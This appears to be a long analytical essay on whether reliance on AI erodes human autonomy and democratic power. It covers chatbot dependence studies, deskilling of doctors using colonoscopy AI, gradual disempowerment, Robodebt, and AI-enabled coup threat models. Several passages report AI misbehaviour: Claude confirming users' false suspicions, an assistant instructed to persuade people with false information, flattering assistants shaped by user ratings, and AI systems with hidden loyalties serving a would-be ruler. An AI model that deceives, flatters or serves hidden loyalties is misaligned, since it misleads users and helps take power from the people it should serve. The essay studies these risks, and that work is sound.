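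A feed can also influence people through their own choices. X's algorithm showed users the accounts of conservative activists, and some users chose to follow them and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Participants who had already chosen the chronological feed were protected, since their views shifted only when the researchers paid them to switch to the algorithmic one. But three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which X sets as the default.

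## Do people give up their own judgement when they rely on AI?

Chatbot users often ask for advice, on anything from writing a letter to whether they should leave a husband, while people scrolling through X's feed have not asked for any. These people are giving up very different things, though critics tend to call all of it dependence.

### Four kinds of reliance

Suppose a tenant is arguing with her landlord over a deposit. If she asks a chatbot to write him a letter, she is delegating a task. If she asks whether he may keep the money and acts on the answer without looking up the law, she is trusting an answer she hasn't checked. After years of this, she may lose the ability to write such a letter or follow a legal argument. If she asks whether she ought to fight or forgive him and adopts the answer as her own aim, she is letting a system set her goals.

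The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes autonomy as self-rule. A person needs values and motives of their own, the freedom and ability to act on them, and enough understanding to choose well. Delegating a task doesn't by itself take any of this away, since a tenant who has a chatbot write a letter can still change it or write the next one herself. Trusting the chatbot's answers without checking them weakens her understanding, and the harm depends on how often they are wrong. Letting it set her goals undermines her autonomy most, because she needs goals of her own to judge whether its help is any good.

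Whether losing a skill matters depends on the skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go using satellite navigation. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, work out what they value or act on those values.

The skills people need to take a task back from AI deserve special protection. On Pettit's account, delegating a task is not domination if people can take it back. A tenant who has lost the ability to write or judge a letter, and can't afford a lawyer, can no longer take that task back.

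### What people hand over to Claude

The largest study of reliance in real use comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had a small Claude model remove irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The ratings measure the potential for harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what a person truly values or did afterwards.

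| What could be distorted | A severe case | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe cases on the other two scales were rarer, but still more common than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

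Users with false beliefs had usually asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, for example that colleagues were spying on them, and built on its agreement. Claude rarely invented the beliefs. Others asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The rates could be too high or too low. In a test, Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could still rate a moderate case as severe. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If Claude wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Other problems could make the rates too low. The first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers also saw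 each conversation separately, so they could miss a person who asked Claude about every decision in a new chat. And people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to find little harm, and outsiders can't repeat the study because only the company has the data. But the authors published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same test, and some results are awkward for Anthropic. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise may only mean that different people were giving ratings, or that users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

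Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. This finding is more important because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. A company that trained its assistant only to please users could unintentionally produce one that flatters them and makes decisions for them. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, they found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour.

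### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Transcripts can't show how well people notice bad advice, because nobody controlled how good the advice was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled this. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 puzzles about subjects such as physics and probability. About half of them then discussed five of the puzzles with an AI. With each student, the AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four puzzles or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer. The students had answered that puzzle correctly and were, on average, 95% sure of their answer.

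| Share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth puzzle | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each puzzle | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers mostly stopped following a bad assistant. When students didn't learn the answers, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, the last puzzle was one the students felt unsure about. Without feedback, 89% accepted the answer from an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, and 90% accepted the answer from one that had always been right.

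The 67% is troubling in a different way because these students had good reason to trust the assistant, and it persuaded two-thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An assistant's past good service does not protect users if it later gets something wrong or its owner decides to slant its answers.

People also followed AI more readily than other people. In the fourth experiment, participants agreed with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last puzzle, a perfect record raised agreement with the AI to 90%, from 55% for an AI that had been right half the time. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers (51% against 45%).

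These conditions were harsher than ordinary use. The researchers told the AI to persuade participants, with false information if necessary, and did not let them look anything up. An ordinary assistant is supposed to give correct answers, and its users can check them elsewhere. The students also had some sense of what was true. On the first four puzzles in the third experiment, those without feedback accepted 81% of the AI's true answers and 48% of its false ones.

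The experiments show what happens when people can't check the advice they get, but they don't measure how often this happens. Jones and colleagues argue that it is common. Bad advice about diet or a career may take years to show, and a failed job application has many possible causes. Some personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

People who are able to check AI's output may still not do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

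### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

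The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study has no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else may have changed between the autumn and the winter. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the two groups of patients differed and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The difference in patients probably matters less than it seems. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should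 have lowered it, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying they were surprised that detection rates fell more in clinics that had started with higher ones. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a clinic that has had three unusually good months will probably do worse in the next three. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

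*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

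| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the kinds of patients the doctors saw.

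Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss is temporary. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. Three of the seven inexperienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss among them.

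Experienced doctors therefore probably don't lose their skill permanently after some months with AI, though they may become less attentive while using it. Neither study included doctors who had learned with AI from their first day and so would have no earlier skill to recover.

### How strong is the evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI can affect how people think, form beliefs and make decisions, but that the effects vary with the person and how they use it. It calls research on AI and critical thinking "nascent" and the gaps in the evidence "major". It says the idea that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a wider failure of institutions remains "highly speculative".

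This caution is warranted for lost skill. The report's main example is the Polish study, but the report came out before the Norwegian trial weakened that evidence. It also cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI gave themselves lower scores for critical thinking. That study can't show whether AI weakened their thinking or people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

The evidence on emotional dependence is just as uncertain. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. If that share still holds among 1.2 billion users, it amounts to about 1.8 million people. Some studies of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that the chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect on it.

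Randomised experiments have directly tested whether people trust AI without checking it, so the evidence on this question is stronger than on the others. For those, companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and few long-term studies exist.

### The case for relying on AI

People have always relied on knowledge they don't have themselves. Patients trust doctors, drivers trust maps and accountants trust calculators. When Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, he left out most of what readers would gain. Someone who insisted on checking everything would have time for little else. Choosing a good adviser takes judgement, and relying on one frees people to think about what they care about most.

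Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this argument about doctors in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They call the change "skill reallocation". When AI watches for polyps, a doctor can focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. But nobody has shown that the Polish doctors used their attention this way, and Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

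AI can also give people choices they didn't have. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can now ask a chatbot, whereas before they might have had to guess or give up. In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the least experienced doctors most. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. A patient might therefore sensibly prefer a doctor who uses AI.

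Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may have got worse through using it on other days. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining how each trial was done. In the worst case, the whole 6-point loss would apply to the comparison doctors, and AI would improve on doctors' original performance by only 2 points instead of 8. A clinic that used AI for half of its patients would then gain 2 points on that half, lose 6 on the other, and do worse overall than before it had AI. The benefit may therefore depend on having AI available all the time, which would also make a clinic dependent on its supplier.

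### Who can check the system, and who can leave it?

Drivers soon find out if a map is wrong. Patients usually can't tell whether a doctor is right, but medical schools, licensing bodies and second opinions provide some checks, whereas a chatbot needs no licence to advise people on their marriages. Sharma and colleagues use doctors to illustrate the difference between potential and actual disempowerment. Doctors control access to medicines and much of what patients know about their own health, so they are trained to respect patients' choices.

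Sometimes only an institution can check the results. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees nothing unusual, and the cancer may appear years later in another doctor's clinic. But a hospital can record how often its doctors find adenomas with and without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. These records would give doctors the kind of feedback that students in Jones and colleagues' study needed before they stopped trusting a bad assistant.

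Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners can easily stop. The Norwegian doctors gave up their AI without measurable harm to their work. Stopping is much harder for the people in the 3,850 conversations where Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe dependence on Claude. In about a quarter of these, the user lacked other sources of support or had rejected them. Stopping is harder still for trainees who never learned to work without AI, which is why van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to practise regularly with it switched off. People can't opt out when a public office uses AI to help judge them.

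### When millions ask the same adviser

Reliance that is harmless for one person can be risky when everybody relies on the same system. Suppose a million people face the same medical decision, and any adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong about it. If each person asks a different, independent adviser, about 50,000 of them get bad advice. The other 950,000 can warn them, and doctors may notice that patients are being told different things. If they all ask one system that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all million do. The average number of people misled is the same, but when the shared system is wrong, nobody has received different advice that could alert the others.

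Switching to another assistant protects people only partly, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Even a low rate of harm can affect many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved as Claude did, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs.

A single supplier can also change or withdraw an AI model that many people rely on. Jones and colleagues ran their first three experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but had to use GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had retired the older model. People who depend on one assistant for everyday decisions have no more say over when it changes than these researchers did.

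## Could governments and economies stop needing the consent of their citizens?

Governments and companies rely on people. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices, buy goods and obey most laws without supervision. This gives them some power even between elections, because a government that loses their cooperation soon struggles to function. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this reliance. People could then lose control of their institutions even if no machine rebelled and no politician seized power.

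### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But institutions also serve people because they need people to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state run without people.

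In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A commuter can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, whether or not they care about him, and he can pay for it because someone wants his work.

States have depended on people in a similar way. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers became more responsive to their subjects largely because they needed taxes and military service from them. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, and the security forces held back. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Security forces often do obey orders to attack protesters, as soldiers had in Beijing four months before Leipzig, but a ruler can't be sure in advance that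 they will.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this limit because it can produce and spread ideas without human believers. Their example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and some models from other companies then adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people posted the conversations, so the example shows only that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

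### What changes when AI can do the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do almost all mental work, there may be little other work left for people to do. Companies would then pay less in wages, households would have less to spend, and governments would collect less tax from workers and more from AI profits.

Employers may bring about this result without wanting it. A company whose managers check every decision could lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially over weapons.

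The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, adds that people who let AI think for them will get worse at thinking and so rely on it more, a cycle he says "leads only in one direction". The evidence from doctors is more mixed, but those doctors learned their trade without AI, and Russell worries mostly about people who will never learn that way.

People can be disempowered even as they get richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the workers' share of it falls from 60% to 12%. Workers' total pay doubles, but their smaller share gives them much less influence over what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Rising wages would not rule this out, because in one of the models they draw on, wages rise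 for a while and then collapse before AI can do everything.

If AI replaced people's work, they could live on state payments, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem. Citizens would depend on the government's generosity, while the government would no longer depend on their productivity for taxes. Living on shares may not protect people either. English landowners held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution, but still lost power to manufacturers whose businesses grew faster.

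### How a loss in one place causes losses elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an industry can influence the institutions that people usually expect to correct it, such as parliament. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway politicians and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise spend their profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more workers, which would then increase their profits.

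The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026) recounts how Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires after its opponents spent $378 million, which suggests how much money an industry or a small group can bring to a political fight. This doesn't prove that the spending decided the result, since voters may simply have disliked the tax. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) thinks that the United States of the 1950s, with its steep taxes and strong competition law, would probably have contained the harm from AI, and that today's inequality will magnify it. If he is right, the outcome depends a good deal on the institutions a country has when AI arrives.

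A little algebra shows what the argument about mutual reinforcement requires. Suppose people lose some economic influence, each point of this costs them *k* points of political influence, and each point of lost political influence costs them another *m* points of economic influence. Then:

total economic loss = initial loss/(1 − k × m)

With an initial loss of 10 points and *k* and *m* both at 0.5, the total loss is about 13 points. With both at 0.9, it is about 53, and if *k* × *m* reaches 1, the loss grows until nothing is left. If people respond to economic losses by organising and gaining political influence, *k* is negative. At −0.5, with *m* still at 0.5, the total is only 8 points. Nobody has measured either number, and influence doesn't divide neatly into points, so confident claims about a runaway process go well beyond the evidence.

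The danger doesn't depend entirely on this feedback, though. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same incentives to use AI act on companies, governments and individuals separately. People could therefore lose influence in all three areas even if a loss in one didn't cause losses in the others.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already need little money from their citizens because they live mainly on income from outside their own economies, such as oil sales. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a preview. A government that collects few taxes gives its citizens less reason to take part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families.

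In the 2024 fiscal year, income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, brought in about 84% of US federal revenue. If a general strike halved the revenue from these taxes, the government would lose 42% of its total revenue and would have to negotiate. If these taxes brought in only 10% of federal revenue, the same strike would cost the government 5%.

Kuwait supports the analogy but also shows its limits. Its citizens pay no personal income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. But for decades before that, Kuwait had one of the most assertive parliaments in the Gulf, even though the state relied on the same oil income.

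Norway fits the analogy worse. It was an established democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it kept taxing its citizens and is still a democracy. Researchers also disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over very long periods and found little sign that oil made them less democratic, while Michael Ross finds a clear harmful effect since about 1980. Some of the countries that lead in AI are old democracies, which may protect them as it protected Norway.

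AI also differs from oil as a source of money. An oil state sells to foreigners with incomes of their own, but if AI replaced workers everywhere, its owners would run short of customers with wages. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies could trade mostly with one another, for example by building more computers. Oil is also easier to tax because oil fields can't be moved, while an AI company can move its profits abroad. A government that depended on those profits might have to give in to the company's demands instead of gaining power over its citizens.

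The comparison with oil understates the risk from AI in one respect, because AI could bring in revenue and also do much of the work of governing. Oil pays for police officers and clerks but can't do their jobs, so even the richest oil state needs people to carry out its orders. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have met this need partly by bringing in foreign workers, and nearly nine in ten of their residents are foreigners who can't vote.

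### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Two rich democracies have already automated part of their power over citizens and left those citizens with poor means of appeal. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought people had not been entitled to. Its computers divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

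A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The scheme would divide his yearly income of A$26,000 evenly and assume that he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when he had correctly reported zero. It would then demand money from him, and he would have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

The government demanded more than A$1.7 billion in this way from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$750 million of it. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, whereas the scheme at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week.

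Some people appealed and won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings in those cases, did not appeal to a level where they would have become public, and kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, when another challenge reached a federal court. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

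In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud for more than a decade. An early official estimate was about 26,000 parents, and the government has since recognised around 40,000 people as victims. Under a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019, a missing signature could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the office used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and one of the factors it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, without knowing why the model had picked them.

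Neither scheme used anything like today's AI. Robodebt relied on division, and the Dutch model was more complicated. But Dutch officials had opened many of the worst cases by hand, treating every client of a suspect childminding agency as a suspect, and the ruinous repayments resulted from the law and judges' rulings. Both governments could probably have done similar harm with enough clerks. Automation made the Australian scheme cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the staff who might have noticed that the calculations made no sense.

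A modern AI system might avoid Robodebt's mistake because it could recognise that a student's income was uneven, but it could also make mistakes that are harder to expose. A lawyer can explain to a judge why dividing annual income by 26 is wrong, but almost nobody could find the fault in a model with billions of learned numbers.

Claimants, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament helped end both schemes. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, although the prime minister's party won the most seats again two months later. These cases are evidence that elected governments can correct such abuses, but that doing so can take years when the victims have little money or influence.

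### Who runs the machinery?

In 2024 the historian Jill Lepore described a wider version of this worry in *The New Yorker*. She used the term "artificial state" for a digital system through which political strategists and companies organise and automate public debate. In such a state, government comes to depend on technology that corporations own, and citizens mostly respond to messages tested on them.

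Lepore's account of tested messages is hard to reconcile with the experiments on persuasion, which found that reaching people is hard and that most of the effect fades. Her point about ownership is more convincing. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, make a similar point about Palantir, an American company that sells software to armies, intelligence services, immigration authorities and police forces. In their view, companies like this build the systems the state increasingly works through, rather than replacing it.

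Governments have long bought equipment from private companies, and a minister can cancel a contract. This limits a company's power only while the ministry can get the job done another way. If the ministry has dismissed the staff who knew how to do it, and no other supplier can take over, the company can set its own terms. Voters can still remove the minister, but the next one will depend on the same supplier.

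### A few people in control

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending to seize power. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes two ways it could end, with a few people holding most of the power or with many non-human actors sharing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described similar dangers in November 2026, when, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said he feared that people would cede control to AI, or that one person, company or country would become far too powerful. Pettit's idea of domination best fits the outcome in which a few people hold most of the power, because they could choose to interfere with everyone else.

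Someone might also pursue such power deliberately. No one can seize or keep a country alone, because thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials have to go along with it, and their refusal has stopped many coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could reduce the number of collaborators a leader needs. Its main concerns are AI workers loyal only to the head of an institution, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful AI.

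Power is still fairly widely spread by that standard. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects rivalry to change this, because countries whose enemies use AI-run forces will need AI to defend themselves, until every military depends on it. She also notes that the top few AI companies are within months of one another, which makes it harder for one of them to dominate as long as the gap stays that small.

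*Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), an article by an author who posts online as nonplus in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

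The figure applies only if both conditions hold, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that would get 11.5% from it. They would still have to add any risk from cases where either condition fails, such as AI that nobody controls.

The 23% is also one author's personal judgement. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the calculation makes the reasoning easier to follow but adds no evidence. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because it attributes most of the danger to people who already lead a country. The author thinks the likeliest routes are that a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because a government can usually see a company becoming too powerful and has the means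 to stop it. If that reasoning is right, people who worry only about technology billionaires are overlooking most of the risk.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks the theorists of gradual disempowerment describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people resist. He bases his case on how societies have responded to earlier technologies. English farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than farm labourers could.

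People also act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off protests, laws or conflicts big enough to change how companies develop it, perhaps before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". Predictions that people will lose power to AI could therefore help prevent that loss.

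Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, and some to reverse course, whereas Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment they fear global and permanent. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has a longer tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of China's companies.

He has identified a real gap. Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would fight for or against their suggested remedies, which range from taxes on AI revenue to limits on what AI may own, though they do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They also suppose that AI surveillance would let a government stop protests before they grew. This assumes that the government already has the power whose growth they are trying to explain.

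The best reply to Jedlička's examples of resistance is that a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters won their limits while studios still needed people to write scripts, and the Luddites' employers still needed workers to run the new machines. If AI can do the work, a strike does the employer little harm. By this reasoning, the examples show that resistance can work early, but they don't show that it will keep working.

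Resistance may also divide people. Jedlička himself expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies against people who have lost work. Differences between countries help only if cautious countries can stay rich and safe alongside the others. The European Union has stayed rich under strict rules so far, but Kulveit and colleagues expect caution to become a greater disadvantage as AI improves.

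Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of concluding that societies always recover by looking only at those that survived. He also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. His argument makes a smooth slide into powerlessness unlikely, but it leaves open how a struggle over AI would end.

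There are already some signs of pushback. IPS Journal's *Enough is enough* describes a November 2026 summit in Paris on the power of the very rich, where control over AI was one of three main subjects. But a summit can't change laws, and this one came two weeks after Californians voted down the tax on billionaires.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative. They expect the pace at which it transforms society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI's abilities improve. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society.

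The first American power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and routines laid out around steam engines. A hospital or tax office that adopts AI similarly has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. If this takes decades, governments will keep needing people for that long, and voters will have several elections in which to object.

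Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people who predict catastrophe reason as if nothing slows the spread of technology. It recommends examining the steps that would lead to a disaster, which writers on AI have rarely done. РБК-Украина's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* reports on a review of 3,184 documents about AI risk, of which only 58 described a complete path to extinction, permanent collapse or a lasting dystopia.

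But gradual disempowerment was supposed to be slow, so slowness doesn't refute it. A loss of influence over forty years might even be harder to oppose than a sudden one, because no single year would look alarming. Kapoor and colleagues can still fairly say that a slow process leaves more chances to correct it.

Institutions also change at different speeds. Australia's welfare department multiplied the number of debt letters it sent in about a year because it expected to save money, while the courts took about three more years to end the practice. If ministries and companies adopt AI quickly and those who check them do not, power shifts even if the average institution changes slowly. Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind the work on AI-enabled coups, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems. This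 would help a court or parliament keep up with the executive.

Kapoor and colleagues call existing institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more robust democratic procedures, so the two sides are closer on reform than their forecasts suggest. They disagree mainly about whether competition will undo such reforms.

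### What would appear first

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, some changes should show in public records long before anyone loses a vote.

| What to measure | A sign that they are right | A sign that they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public revenue | Taxes on wages shrink as a share, and governments then listen less to wage earners | The share shrinks, but services and rights hold up |
| Workers' share of income | It falls well below 60% and stays there | It stays near 60% as AI use spreads |
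| Staffing of tax, welfare and police offices | AI replaces the people who could refuse an order or overrule a decision | AI takes over paperwork, and people keep those powers |
| Appeals | Few people reach a human, and agencies carry on after losing | Appeals succeed, and agencies change the rule for everyone |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest further measures, including AI's share of the economy, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Legal complexity is a poor measure, because laws were growing longer and more complicated well before AI.

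Any of these figures can mislead by itself. The workers' share of income could fall because of trade or weaker unions. Governments might tax AI profits heavily because voters asked them to, which would be a sign of democratic control. The number of appeals is less informative than how often they succeed and what the agency does next. Both showed a problem with Robodebt in 2017, when the department lost before Carney and kept sending letters.

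Comparing countries would provide a harder test. Someone who accepts the argument should predict that, by 2035, the governments whose reliance on wage taxes has fallen most will also have done most to restrict voting, protest or the right of appeal. A sceptic should predict no such link. Norway and Kuwait show why the comparison must account for how democratic each country was at the start.

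## What does each mistake cost, and what should be done before the answer is known?

Lawmakers have to decide now whether to restrict AI, rather than wait until 2035 to see which countries' citizens have lost influence. They could restrict something that never threatened self-government, or leave people dependent on companies and public offices that nobody can challenge any more.

### What overreaction costs

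A restriction can take away something useful with little benefit. The Comics Code nearly destroyed horror and crime comics, and youth crime remained a problem. A rule that stopped chatbots from discussing the law might protect some people from bad advice, but it would leave a tenant who can't afford a lawyer with no advice.

Warnings about false information can also make people doubt true information. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced people's belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

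This side effect can outweigh the benefit if most of what people read is true. Suppose somebody reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning lowers belief in false stories by 10 percentage points and in true ones by 2. On average, the reader then believes 0.5 fewer false stories and 1.9 fewer true ones.

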